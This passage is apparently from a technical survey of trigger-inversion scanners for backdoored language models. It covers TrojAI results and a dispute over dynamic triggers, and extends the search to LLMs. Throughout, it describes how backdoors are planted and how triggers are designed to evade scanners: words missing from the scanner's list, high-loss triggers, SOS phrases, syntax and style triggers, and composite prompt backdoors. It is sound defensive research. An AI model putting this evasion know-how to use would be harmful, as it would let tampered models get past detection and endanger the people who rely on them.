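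These results are also a partial check on the search. If the ASR figures refer to the attackers' real triggers, training a model to ignore the inverted trigger also made it ignore the real one, which suggests that the two have something in common inside the model. But further training on correctly labelled text can weaken a trojan by itself, and the experiment did not test random words in place of the inverted trigger, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from finding the right trigger.

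A defender scanning an unknown model cannot repeat this check, because measuring the real trigger's ASR requires knowing the trigger. The defender can still measure the loss of clean accuracy, which was between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points here. Li and colleagues argue that this loss is a reason to unlearn only after detecting a trojan, and it means that a false alarm can make a clean model slightly worse.

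## Results in the TrojAI competition

NIST knew which TrojAI models contained trojans, so it could score a scanner on hundreds of models that the scanner's developers had never seen. A defender who has only one model, and doesn't know whether it contains a trojan, cannot score a scanner this way.

### The text rounds

Between March 2021 and January 2022, NIST produced five sets of text models, with 6,522 models in all. Reese and colleagues list them as follows (the tasks come partly from other sources):

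| Round | Date | Task | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2021 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| 6 | April 2021 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| 7 | May 2021 | Named entities | 192 | 384 | 384 |
| 8 | September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| 9 | January 2022 | Probably a mixture | 210 | 420 | 420 |

Rounds 5 and 6 used classifiers based on DistilBERT and GPT-2, and round 5 also included BERT. The triggers were characters, words or phrases. In round 5 the phrases were meaningful, unlike the random strings of round 6. Some triggers were more than 30 words long, and a model could have several.

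Round 7 added two architectures, MobileBERT and RoBERTa, and used only label-specific triggers. Each trigger made the model label one type of entity as another, for example a person as a place. A global trigger changed the label of every entity of that type, while a local trigger changed only the label of the entity next to it. The round 8 models answered a question by marking where the answer appeared in a passage, and some of their triggers worked only when placed in the question.

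The January 2022 set must be round 9, because it is the only set dated between round 8 and round 10, an object-detection round. It probably combined the earlier text tasks. Its name, "nlp-summary-jan2022", could instead mean that the models summarise texts, but Reese and colleagues name only sentiment, named entities and question answering when they describe the programme's text work before large language models. Liu and colleagues report results for rounds 5 to 7 and Shen and colleagues for rounds 6 to 8, so neither team's published figures cover round 9.

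NIST released the training models with the answers, but kept the test and holdout models on its own computers. Each team had to pack its scanner into a container, a single file with all the software the scanner needs. NIST ran the container on a machine with one graphics processor and no network connection. According to Reese and colleagues, this stopped teams from examining the test models by hand instead of building a program to do it.

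The teams saw their scores and could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could adjust a scanner to the test set by trial and error. Reese and colleagues compare this to gradient ascent by hand. NIST used the holdout set to measure how much these adjustments had inflated the test scores.

### Scoring a scanner

For each model, a scanner had to return a probability $p$ that the model was trojaned. NIST scored these probabilities by their cross-entropy,

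$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $y_i$ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better. A scanner that returns 0.5 for every model scores 0.693, and IARPA set a goal of half that, 0.3465. A scanner that is right about 89 per cent of the time, and always gives its verdict a probability of 0.89, would just meet the goal.

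This rule penalises overconfidence heavily. If PICCOLO had given each of its verdicts on the round 6 test set a probability of 0.907, its accuracy there, its cross-entropy would have been 0.31, which meets the goal. A probability of 0.99 for the same verdicts would have raised the cross-entropy to 0.44, missing the goal.

Reese and colleagues write that teams spent a lot of time calibrating their probabilities and soon learned to avoid values close to 0 and 1. NIST later switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a scanner that ranks the models well isn't penalised for overconfidence.

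### PICCOLO on the leaderboard

Liu and colleagues compare PICCOLO's scores with the best that any other team achieved:

| Round | Scanner | CE, test | CE, holdout | ROC-AUC, test | ROC-AUC, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | PICCOLO | 0.325 | 0.267 | 0.936 | 0.956 |
| | Best rival | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| 6 | PICCOLO | 0.255 | 0.296 | 0.943 | 0.918 |
| | Best rival | 0.362 | 0.404 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
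| 7 | PICCOLO | 0.297 | 0.321 | 0.920 | 0.917 |
| | Best rival | 0.330 | 0.343 | 0.908 | 0.895 |

PICCOLO came first in rounds 6 and 7. In round 6 it was the only scanner to meet the goal, and by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues call it the only solution to beat the goal "for rounds 6 and 7", but their table shows that the best rival also met the goal in round 7. The claim is correct only if it means that no other scanner met the goal in both rounds.

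The holdout scores suggest that trial and error on the test set had a modest effect. In round 6, PICCOLO's cross-entropy was 0.041 worse on the holdout models than on the test models, and the best rival's was 0.042 worse. The differences were smaller in round 7, and in round 5 both scanners did better on the holdout set. PICCOLO kept its lead on the holdout models in both rounds it won.

Round 5 results differed because the training, test and holdout models had many triggers in common. As far as Liu and colleagues know, the best rival methods were trained detectors, which measure features of a model and learn from labelled examples which values indicate a trojan. If the test models contain the same triggers as the training models, a detector only has to recognise the effects of triggers from its training. A trigger search doesn't benefit from this overlap because it starts afresh with each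 model.

Round 5 also gave the detectors more than 800 trojaned models to learn from, while round 6 gave them 24. NIST made its training sets smaller over time to encourage methods that would work on unfamiliar trojans.

PICCOLO's own round 5 entry also used a detector trained to tell trojaned models from clean ones by the importance vectors from the word discriminativity analysis. Without this detector, PICCOLO's accuracy on the test set was 0.872. At that accuracy, a scanner equally confident in all its verdicts could not have scored below 0.38, so PICCOLO may well have needed the trained detector to meet the goal.

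### PICCOLO, GBDA and T-Miner

Liu and colleagues also compared PICCOLO with their adapted version of GBDA and with T-Miner, a scanner from 2021. T-Miner trains a text generator for each suspect model, teaching it to make the smallest possible changes to random strings of words that cause a misclassification. It then tests whether any of the words that the generator inserts most often has a high ASR. Combining the results for the different architectures gives these accuracies:

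| Models | PICCOLO | Adapted GBDA | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5, training set | 0.890 | 0.694 | 0.500 |
| Round 5, test set | 0.872 | 0.740 | 0.570 |
| Round 6, training set | 0.917 | 0.771 | 0.500 |
| Round 6, test set | 0.907 | 0.698 | 0.520 |
| Small recurrent networks | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.883 |

T-Miner was so slow that the team ran it on only 100 test models per architecture. Its accuracy was close to 0.5 because it labelled nearly every model clean. In the round 6 sample, it detected nine of 100 trojaned models and wrongly flagged five of 100 clean ones. On model #231, whose trigger is "immensity", T-Miner's generator inserted different words into different texts, including "minority", "concord" and "robbers". None of these three had an ASR above 0.3.

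The last row of the table covers 103 models of the kind used in the original work on T-Miner. These are gated recurrent units, a simpler and older type of network than a transformer. T-Miner worked much better on these models, and GBDA was almost as accurate as PICCOLO, so the large differences between the scanners appeared only on transformers.

The scanners also differed in speed. PICCOLO took between 279 and 513 seconds per sentiment model, depending on the architecture, and GBDA between 281 and 480. T-Miner took 52 minutes on average.

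Detection rates also varied with the type of trigger. The next table gives the share of trojaned models that each scanner detected. It combines training and test models for rounds 5 and 6, but covers only training models for round 7 because NIST had not yet released the answers for the test set.

| Round | Trigger | PICCOLO | Adapted GBDA | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Character | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
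| | Word | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| | Phrase | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| | Several triggers | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 6 | Character | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| | Word | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| | Phrase | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 7 | Character | 1.00 | – | – |
| | Word | 0.94 | – | – |
| | Phrase | 0.84 | – | – |

Phrases were the hardest triggers for all three scanners. In round 5, PICCOLO missed 76 of the 241 models with a single phrase trigger, and those 76 were more than half of the trojans it missed in that round. It missed most of the models whose trigger was a 31-word sentence beginning "An Outside Context Problem".

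Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to the length and complexity of the round 5 phrases. Their vocabulary may also have contributed. A sentence made of ordinary words shares most of them with clean reviews of both labels, so no single word reliably indicates the trigger. A word such as "needfully", from one of the round 6 phrases, is rare enough in clean reviews that the classifier could rely on it. A model with several triggers was easier to detect because the scanner had to find only one.

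### DBS and the other searches

Shen and colleagues compared DBS with five other methods. Three, like DBS, use gradients to look for triggers: ASCC, Wallace and colleagues' token-replacement method (universal adversarial triggers), and a softmax search followed by a beam search. The other two are T-Miner and a genetic search, which needs no gradients. The genetic search starts with 300 candidate sequences and, over ten generations, favours those with a higher ASR and changes them at random.

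These are the accuracies on the test sets, with the average time per model in seconds:

| Method | Round 6, sentiment | Round 7, named entities | Round 8, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 0.954 (202 s) | 0.916 (599 s) | 0.905 (532 s) |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.854 (251 s) | 0.897 (718 s) | 0.783 (613 s) |
| Softmax with beam search | 0.842 (285 s) | 0.692 (789 s) | 0.726 (702 s) |
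| ASCC | 0.766 (209 s) | 0.686 (640 s) | 0.695 (563 s) |
| Genetic search | 0.798 (1,736 s) | 0.638 (3,720 s) | 0.667 (4,310 s) |
| T-Miner | 0.520 (3,076 s) | – | – |

DBS was the most accurate method in every round and the fastest, though the other gradient methods took only a little longer. The genetic search took six to nine times as long as DBS and was much less accurate. Because it was so slow, Shen and colleagues tested it on a smaller sample of 548 models over the three rounds. They ran T-Miner only on sentiment models, since adapting it to the other tasks would have taken a lot of work.

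On named entities, however, DBS scored only slightly higher than universal adversarial triggers, 0.916 against 0.897, a difference of seven models out of 360. Chance could easily produce that difference, unless the two methods failed on almost exactly the same models. A search that moves directly from one real token to another was therefore about as good on this task as one that gradually sharpens a mixture of tokens. On question answering, DBS led universal adversarial triggers by 12 percentage points.

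This comparison omits PICCOLO, although all six of its developers also worked on DBS. On the round 6 test set of 480 models, DBS made about 22 mistakes and PICCOLO made 45. In round 7, PICCOLO's accuracy was slightly lower than DBS's on the test set, at 0.898, but higher on the training set, at 0.943 compared with 0.917. The evidence that DBS improved on PICCOLO therefore comes mainly from the sentiment models.

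### How far to trust the comparisons

The PICCOLO and DBS teams also adapted the methods they used for comparison. Shen and colleagues, for instance, ran universal adversarial triggers with only the best candidate at each position, which turns off the beam search that helps the method avoid wrong tokens. With a wider search, the method might have matched DBS on named entities or done better on the other tasks.

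ASCC searched the whole vocabulary with its entropy penalty set to the value recommended for short lists of synonyms. The genetic search tried roughly 3,000 ten-token sequences per run, a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. All the gradient methods used the number of epochs and the learning rate that the team had chosen for DBS. Using the same settings makes the run times easier to compare, but it doesn't show how accurate each method could be with its own settings.

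GBDA was also at a disadvantage because the adapted version classified models using only the ASR of the tokens it found, while PICCOLO could fall back on its word discriminativity analysis. Without that analysis, PICCOLO loses about two-thirds of its lead over GBDA on the round 6 test set.

Both teams also set their thresholds using competition models or by experiment, so the results may not carry over to models from another source. On question answering, DBS had an accuracy of 0.975 on the training set, which includes the models used to choose its threshold, but 0.905 on the test set. The other methods lost between 10 and 11 points, so the test models may have been harder, but thresholds fitted too closely to the training models could have caused part of the decline.

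Some of the model counts also disagree. Shen and colleagues say in one place that they tested DBS on 1,584 TrojAI models and in another that they tested it on 1,548. This is probably not a misprint, because NIST's training and test sets for rounds 6 to 8 contain 1,584 models, but the detailed description of the experiment includes only 540 of the 576 from round 7, which leaves 1,548. They do not explain why 36 models are missing. They also once assign the sentiment models to round 5 and count 548 of them, although the 48 training and 480 test models clearly belong to round 6 and add up to 528.

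PICCOLO's results have a larger gap. Liu and colleagues count 1,648 models in the round 5 training set, eight fewer than NIST, but report results for only 1,498. Of these, 828 are trojaned and 670 are clean, so nearly all the missing models must be clean. If PICCOLO raised false alarms on them as often as on the other clean models, its accuracy would stay about the same. If it flagged all of them, which is very unlikely, its accuracy would fall from 0.89 to about 0.80.

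The leaderboard scores are the best protection against all these problems, because NIST itself ran the scanners on models that the teams could not inspect. The scores support PICCOLO's results in rounds 6 and 7, including the round 7 test accuracy, which the team also obtained through NIST's server. Shen and colleagues give no leaderboard scores for DBS. Reese and colleagues' account of DBS is not an independent check, because the Purdue team wrote it and repeated figures from its own paper.

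Other researchers could rerun the experiments, because NIST has published its datasets and PurduePAML has released the code the team submitted for rounds 5 to 7. Li and colleagues later tested DBS independently, but they used a newer and much larger language model than any in these rounds, so their results do not contradict the TrojAI figures.

### Trigger inversion and weight analysis

The main alternative to trigger inversion in TrojAI was weight analysis, which looks for signs of a trojan in a model's weights without giving the model any text. One version computes the average, spread and extreme values of the weights in each layer, along with measures of the layer's structure, and passes them to a trained detector, which can classify a new model almost immediately.

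Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models got larger. It achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the TrojAI rounds. Weight analysis worked best on small models when the defender had a set of known models for comparison. It was much less effective on large and complex models, where a trojan changes the overall statistics very little.

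This judgement covers the whole programme, including images, malware detectors and game-playing agents, so it is only a rough guide to text classifiers. The round 5 results show that trained detectors can win when the triggers are familiar. Weight analysis also did well in some later rounds. In round 15, which was probably a second question-answering round judging by the dates, one weight-analysis detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the best other method.

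How NIST trained the models also affected which approach had the advantage. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights, so even two clean models can end up with very different weights, which makes the effect of a trojan hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Models fine-tuned from the same public model keep weights close to the original, so an unusual change is easier to see. NIST trained from scratch wherever it could, partly to make the task harder. Trigger inversion is less affected by this variation because it tests how a model responds to inputs.

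Trigger inversion can also give the defender a word or phrase to type into the model, while weight analysis gives only a probability that the model is trojaned. But false alarms were a problem for TrojAI teams throughout the programme. Reese and colleagues report that many came from ordinary classification errors, and that a model which consistently mislabels one kind of input can look much like a trojaned one. NIST tried to reduce the problem by releasing only models with high accuracy, but a defender cannot set that requirement for a model found online.

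The Indiana University team in TrojAI suggested screening a large number of models with weight analysis and checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion. At 202 seconds per model, DBS needs about 27 hours for the 480 models in the round 6 test set, and a quick screen that cleared half of them would save more than 13 hours. The screen would also clear some trojaned models by mistake, and DBS would never examine them.

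## Triggers and attackers that defeat the search

According to Liu and colleagues, the TrojAI organisers built their trojaned models with common and recent attacks from the research literature. A real attacker could read the papers on PICCOLO and DBS and choose a trigger that these scanners handle badly. The search works only if it can express the trigger, the trigger has a low loss, part of a long trigger has an effect on its own, and the trigger consists of fixed words. An attacker can break any of these assumptions. A clean model can also cause a false alarm by responding strongly to words nobody planted.

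### Words missing from the dictionary

PICCOLO can only return words on its list, so the simplest attack is to use a word that isn't there. To test this, Liu and colleagues made two longer lists, of 14,000 and 21,000 words. They trojaned 80 classifiers with triggers missing from the original list of 7,000 words but present in the 14,000-word list. Another 80 had triggers found only in the longest list. Half of the triggers were single words and half were phrases. PICCOLO detected these shares of the trojaned models:

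| Size of PICCOLO's list | Triggers from the 14,000-word list | Triggers only in the 21,000-word list |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 14,000 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 21,000 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

When PICCOLO misses one of these models, the scan looks like that of a clean model. The search returns ordinary words, and none of them flips the model's prediction on enough sentences or stands out in the later analysis.

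More surprisingly, PICCOLO still detected over half of the models whose triggers it could not identify. False alarms are unlikely to explain this, because PICCOLO flagged only 5 per cent of the clean DistilBERT models in the round 6 test set. A trigger word missing from PICCOLO's list may share tokens with listed words, or have a similar embedding, so that a listed word partly activates the trojan. Liu and colleagues do not investigate the reason.

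A longer list helps only if the attacker chooses a word that someone would think to include, so an invented word or an unusual misspelling could still escape. Liu and colleagues point out that the token-level version of PICCOLO needs no list, and they treat its accuracy as a lower bound. But that bound applies only if the defender runs the token-level version. DBS avoids the problem because it always searches over tokens.

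The experiment included no clean models, so it doesn't measure how many more false alarms a longer list causes. Tripling the number of words gives the search more chances to find one that flips a clean model's prediction by accident.

### Triggers with a high loss

An attacker can also make the trigger harder to recognise once the search reaches it. Under the loss-floor attack by Shen and colleagues, the search may find exactly the right words and still report a clean model, because the loss for those words is above the threshold. At the highest floor they tried, DBS did little better than guessing.

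Liu and colleagues tried two similar attacks on PICCOLO. The first targets the word discriminativity analysis by adding the trigger's own score to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\,(\theta_w\cdot I_\ell)$$

Here $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary loss on the clean and poisoned texts, and $\lambda$ controls how much weight training puts on lowering the score. The second attack runs trigger inversion during training and penalises the model when the search gives a high probability to the real trigger words.

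With the first attack, PICCOLO's detection rate fell to 0.70 at worst, for a character trigger whose ASR had dropped to 0.46. With the second, it fell to 0.60 at worst, again for a character trigger, with an ASR of 0.63. As long as the trigger's ASR stayed above 0.7, PICCOLO detected at least 80 per cent of the models. Each setting had only ten models, so a rate of 0.80 means it missed two.

Each of these attacks targets one part of PICCOLO. If the attacker lowers a word's discriminativity score but leaves its ASR high, the word can still cause the model to fail the ASR test. Combining the two attacks would be a harder test of PICCOLO, but Liu and colleagues do not report doing so.

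PICCOLO was also tested on models with two, four or eight triggers, each linked to a different set of ten coordinates in the transformer's summary vector. It still detected at least 88 per cent of these models. This is not surprising, since more triggers give the scanner more chances to find one.

### Is a trigger with a low success rate useful?

Both teams argue that the strongest versions of their attacks are not a serious threat because the triggers work too rarely. At the loss floor that defeated DBS, for example, the question-answering triggers had an attack success rate of only 0.43.

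This would matter to an attacker who needs the trigger to work on every text, but an attacker who trained the model can keep a copy and test texts before using them. They could write several versions of a review, add the trigger to each and submit one that works. If each version had an independent 43 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would work 94 per cent of the time. The versions aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the attacker can write more of them.

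The defender can't easily solve this by lowering PICCOLO's ASR threshold from 0.9, because a threshold of 0.5 would flag clean models too. In one clean sentiment model described in *CLIBE*, the words "cross kook" had an ASR of 0.55.

### Triggers that work only as a whole

Both scanners can often detect a long trigger from part of it. SOS, an attack published in 2021, aims to prevent this.

With ordinary poisoning, the classifier can learn to recognise a trigger phrase by one of its words. SOS adds training texts that contain only part of the phrase, with their correct labels. To fit these examples, the classifier has to respond only to the full phrase.

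This makes the gradient much less useful. As in the "immensity" example, suppose that the trojan's effect is the product $abc$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights that the search gives to the three trigger tokens in their correct positions. The benefit of increasing $a$ is then

$$\frac{\partial(abc)}{\partial a} = bc$$

If the search starts with equal weights on all of BERT's 30,522 tokens, the gradient for the first trigger token, $bc$, is about one billionth. If that token worked alone and the effect were simply $a$, the gradient would be 1. With SOS, the gradient therefore does little to move the search towards any of the right tokens until it has found the others.

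Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 20 trojaned SOS models and 20 clean ones, all trained on film reviews. The lowest losses it found for the trojaned and clean models were much closer together than with other attacks. DBS classified 35 of the 40 models correctly (an accuracy of 0.875), but only with the loss threshold raised from 0.3 to 1. Shen and colleagues seem to have picked this threshold after seeing the losses. If so, a defender who had to set the threshold in advance could expect lower accuracy.

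SOS was also the hardest trojan to remove by training the model to ignore the inverted trigger. The table includes Hidden Killer and Combination Lock, two attacks that rewrite sentences:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | 0.978 | 0.095 | 0.901 | 0.899 |
| Combination Lock | 0.958 | 0.072 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
| SOS | 0.922 | 0.256 | 0.912 | 0.907 |

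After the repair, the SOS trigger still worked on about a quarter of the texts, averaged over the 20 models. The inverted triggers may have contained only parts of the real phrases. An SOS model has already learned to ignore those parts, so further training on them would do little to weaken the full trigger. The average could also hide large differences between models. It would be about the same if the trojan survived intact in four models and nearly disappeared from the other 16.

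Liu and colleagues did not test PICCOLO against SOS. PICCOLO's word discriminativity analysis might be less effective there, because it checks for reliance on single words, which SOS training discourages.

### Triggers made of syntax or synonyms

Hidden Killer uses sentence structure as its trigger instead of a fixed phrase. The attacker uses a language model to rewrite sentences into a particular structure, such as one that opens with a subordinate clause. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The classifier learns to give the target label to sentences with that structure, whatever they are about.

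Combination Lock replaces words with synonyms according to a secret pattern. In Liu and colleagues' example, "almost gags on its own gore" becomes "practically gags around its own gore". The trigger is the pattern of substitutions, so the words again differ between sentences.

Both teams report good results against Hidden Killer and Combination Lock, which is surprising because both methods search for a few fixed words. Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 240 models for each attack, half of them clean. Adding up their results gives an accuracy of 0.95 for Hidden Killer and 0.92 for Combination Lock, and no group of models had an accuracy below 0.90. In a test with 40 models per attack, DBS reached 0.95 for Hidden Killer and 1.00 for Combination Lock.

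The rewriting left telltale words. In the film-review data for Hidden Killer, "when you" appeared three times in the clean training texts and 120 times in the poisoned ones. "When they" went from zero to 44. A classifier could learn to associate these phrases with the target label as well as, or instead of, the sentence structure. Combination Lock had a similar weakness. From eight of its models, PICCOLO recovered 17 words that each had an ASR of 1.0 on a set of inputs, and these words were much more common in poisoned texts than in clean ones.

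The scanners therefore succeeded by finding a side effect of the rewriting. They would have less to find if the attacker used more varied wording.

### The dispute over dynamic triggers

*CLIBE* challenges these results, arguing that trigger inversion cannot reliably detect dynamic triggers, whose wording changes from text to text. It reran PICCOLO and DBS on three kinds of dynamic trigger. The first was the sentence structure from Hidden Killer, and the second was a writing style, such as that of poetry or song lyrics. The third was a perplexity trigger, where the attacker has a language model continue each text and the classifier learns to recognise the machine-written ending.

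The models classified film reviews, restaurant reviews, news topics and toxic comments. For each trigger, dataset and architecture, the team used 40 trojaned and 40 clean models. The next table gives the ROC-AUC averaged over the four datasets:

| Trigger | Architecture | PICCOLO | DBS | CLIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | BERT | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Style | BERT | 0.52 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
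| | RoBERTa | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Syntax | BERT | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The last column is the team's own scanner, also called CLIBE. It looks for a trojan by changing the model's weights instead of its input. For each pair of labels, it takes up to 80 texts with the first label and slightly adjusts one layer until the model gives them the second. It then tests the adjusted model on other texts. In a trojaned model, the adjustment tends to activate the trojan, so the other texts move towards the second label by very similar amounts. In a clean model, the effect varies more. This method doesn't need to express the trigger in words, but it gives the defender no phrase to test.

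CLIBE did less well on label-specific triggers. For syntax triggers in news classifiers, its ROC-AUC was 0.76, slightly below PICCOLO's 0.78.

The two teams' results for Hidden Killer are hard to reconcile. On BERT models trained on film reviews, Liu and colleagues report that PICCOLO caught 18 of 20 trojaned models and flagged one of 20 clean ones. In the rerun, with the same attack, dataset and architecture, it caught four of 40 trojaned models and flagged four of 40 clean ones.

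The *CLIBE* technical report argues that the telltale phrases are too weak to expose the trojan. It tests this by inserting the 12 most common opening phrases into clean reviews and running them through ten trojaned models. "When you", which opened about a third of the poisoned sentences, had an average ASR of 0.41, and no single phrase exceeded 0.50. "When you" and "if you" together reached only 0.63.

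A phrase that works on 60 per cent of reviews could pass the test if the defender picked the right sentences by chance. For 20 sentences drawn from 400, the team calculates a probability of 0.003 that the phrase flips at least 18. PICCOLO requires 19, which lowers the probability to about 0.0004. On this account, the original results depended on a lucky choice of sentences.

But the calculation applies to a single phrase chosen in advance. PICCOLO optimises its words on the same sentences it uses for the test, then tries hundreds of candidates. The chance that at least one passes is therefore higher than calculated, although it is hard to say by how much.

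The poisoned texts may also have differed. Liu and colleagues counted "when you" 120 times and "when the" 83 times. In the *CLIBE* data, "when you" opened 32 per cent of the poisoned sentences and "when the" only 0.9 per cent. The teams may have counted phrases differently, but the rewriting could also have produced different telltale words.

The *CLIBE* team chose each older scanner's threshold to give the best results on the models under test, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.10, which favours PICCOLO and DBS. But they put PICCOLO at a disadvantage by scoring it only by the ASR of its words, leaving out the discriminativity analysis that had exposed many of the trojans in round 6. According to the technical report, the Hidden Killer models were not especially sensitive to the words PICCOLO found, so the analysis might not have helped much here.

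The results also varied widely between datasets. For style triggers, DBS perfectly separated trojaned from clean RoBERTa models on film reviews, but its ROC-AUC on restaurant reviews was 0.37. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which case applies, so a clean result from either scanner is weak evidence that a model has no dynamic trigger.

### Clean models with triggers of their own

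A natural trigger is a word or phrase that flips the classification of most inputs in a model that nobody has poisoned. Training can create one by accident. If a rare word appears only in positive reviews, the training data contains the same association as if an attacker had put the word there, and the classifier may learn the same rule.

A trigger search examines only the finished model, so it cannot distinguish a natural trigger from a planted one. Both can consist of real words, have a high attack success rate (ASR) and reach a low loss. Testing the words more carefully doesn't help, because natural triggers also change the model's answers.

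*CLIBE* reports that, on toxicity classifiers, PICCOLO tended to find words with a high ASR even in the clean models. On the BERT models, PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was 0.30, 0.46 and 0.16 for the three kinds of trigger. All three are below 0.5, so a clean model usually looked more suspicious than a trojaned one. The task may be partly responsible, because a single insult can make almost any polite comment toxic, so even a perfect classifier has words that flip its answer.

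PICCOLO and DBS can use a clean model during the search to avoid words like these, which affect every good classifier. The search can still find a natural trigger specific to the model under test, since the clean model may not respond to it.

A suspicious result on a model found online can be just as hard to interpret. The *CLIBE* team scanned 49 popular language models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and flagged three. Two made few mistakes when the team tested them with dynamic triggers. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96 per cent of the texts with a perplexity trigger.

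The team suspects that someone planted a trojan in this model, but a badly trained classifier could also score a toxic comment as less toxic when it has a harmless machine-written ending, even if no one had tampered with it. The weakness is dangerous either way for someone relying on the classifier to filter comments, because anyone who discovers it can use it. Distinguishing a trojan from poor training is still essential for establishing whether the developer tampered with the model.

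False alarms become a larger problem when trojans are rare. On the round 6 test set, PICCOLO detected 89 per cent of the trojaned models and flagged 7.5 per cent of the clean ones. If one in 100 models on a website had a trojan and these rates held there, PICCOLO would flag about 89 trojaned models and 740 clean ones out of every 10,000, so only about one in nine of its warnings would be correct. More than nine in ten of its warnings were correct in the competition, where half of the test models had trojans.

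## Applying the search to generative language models

A generative language model writes text instead of choosing a label. Given a prompt, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds that token to the text and repeats. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots work this way. An attacker can plant a trojan in an LLM in much the same way as in a classifier. The trigger then makes the model write text the attacker chose, such as praise for a politician or a command that deletes a database.

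Cheng and colleagues observe that most defences were designed for text classification and do not address generative models. PICCOLO and DBS both rely on a short list of possible targets, a set of inputs that the trigger should change, and a loss that is close to zero for the real trigger, all of which change when the model is an LLM.

### From two labels to an unknown text

A scanner for a sentiment classifier runs one search for each of two labels. In an LLM, the target can be any sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary $V$ and a target of $k$ tokens, the number of possible targets is

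$$|V|^k$$

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example target "Micheal! He is the best", which is seven tokens long in LLaMA2-7B. That model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3\times10^{31}$, possible targets of that length. Newer models have larger vocabularies. With 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000 possible targets of one token, 16 billion of two and about $10^{51}$ of ten.

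DBS took 202 seconds to scan a sentiment model in TrojAI's round 6. If the search for each possible target took that long, covering all one-token targets would take about 300 days, and covering all two-token targets would take about 100,000 years. The defender also doesn't know how long the target is.

### Prompts without a wrong answer

To test a trigger on a sentiment classifier, the defender inserts it into negative reviews and counts how many the classifier then labels positive. A generative model gives no such label, and a prompt such as "Name two national parks in the USA" has many good answers, so the defender has to compare the response with the suspected target text. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual attack success rate (ASR) for generated text as a measure of how well the output matches or contains the attacker's chosen answer.

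Exact matching is too strict for an imperfect search. When Shen and colleagues adapted older scanners to LLMs, exact matching gave an ASR of zero for almost every model, so they switched to BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and short phrases between two texts from 0 to 1.

A composite backdoor attack puts one trigger phrase in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and another in the user's message. The attacker trains the model to respond normally when only one phrase is present. A search that inserts tokens in only one of these places cannot activate the trojan, and a search that covers both has the same weak gradient as it does against SOS.

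### A low loss depends on guessing the target

For a trigger $t$ and a target $a = (a_1,\dots,a_k)$, the inversion loss becomes

$$L(t,a) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\sum_{j=1}^{k} -\log P(a_j \mid x\oplus t,\; a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

where $D'$ is now a small set of clean prompts. The real trigger has a low loss only if the defender has also guessed the target's wording. In one of Shen and colleagues' test models, the target was "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice". Suppose the trigger gives "animal" a probability of 0.99 as the first token. A defender who guesses "cruelty to animals is acceptable" has the right idea, but "cruelty" now has a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss is at least 4.6 even with the exact trigger. DBS would reject it and keep searching.

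The summed loss also grows with the length of the target. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.97 each have a total loss of 0.61, while one such token has a loss of 0.03. A fixed threshold therefore has to apply to the average loss per token, or it will penalise long targets.

A low loss is weaker evidence of a trojan in a generative model than in a classifier. Chatbots follow instructions, so a clean one will usually reply "banana" if the inserted text tells it to answer only with that word. DBS can fill ten token positions, which is enough to spell out such an instruction. A low loss on a long, unusual target would be better evidence, because a ten-token trigger is too short to spell out the target.

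### What grows and what hardly changes

The relaxation itself copes well with a larger vocabulary. For one token to reach a weight of 0.99 when its rivals all have equal scores, its lead has to be

$$d = T\ln\big(99\,(|V|-1)\big)$$

The lead grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary, so about four times as many tokens raise it by only a tenth. The table compares BERT with LLaMA3-8B:

| | BERT sentiment classifier | LLaMA3-8B |
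|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 30,522 | about 128,000 |
| Score lead for a weight of 0.99 | 14.9T | 16.4T |
| Scores for a ten-token trigger | 305,220 | about 1.3 million |
| Model parameters | about 0.11 billion | about 8 billion |
| Possible targets of $k$ tokens | 2 labels | about $128{,}000^k$ |

Mixing the embeddings for ten trigger positions in LLaMA3-8B takes about five billion multiplications, fewer than the model needs to process one ordinary token. Testing a known target also takes little compute, because the defender can supply the whole text and get the probabilities of all its tokens from a single forward pass.

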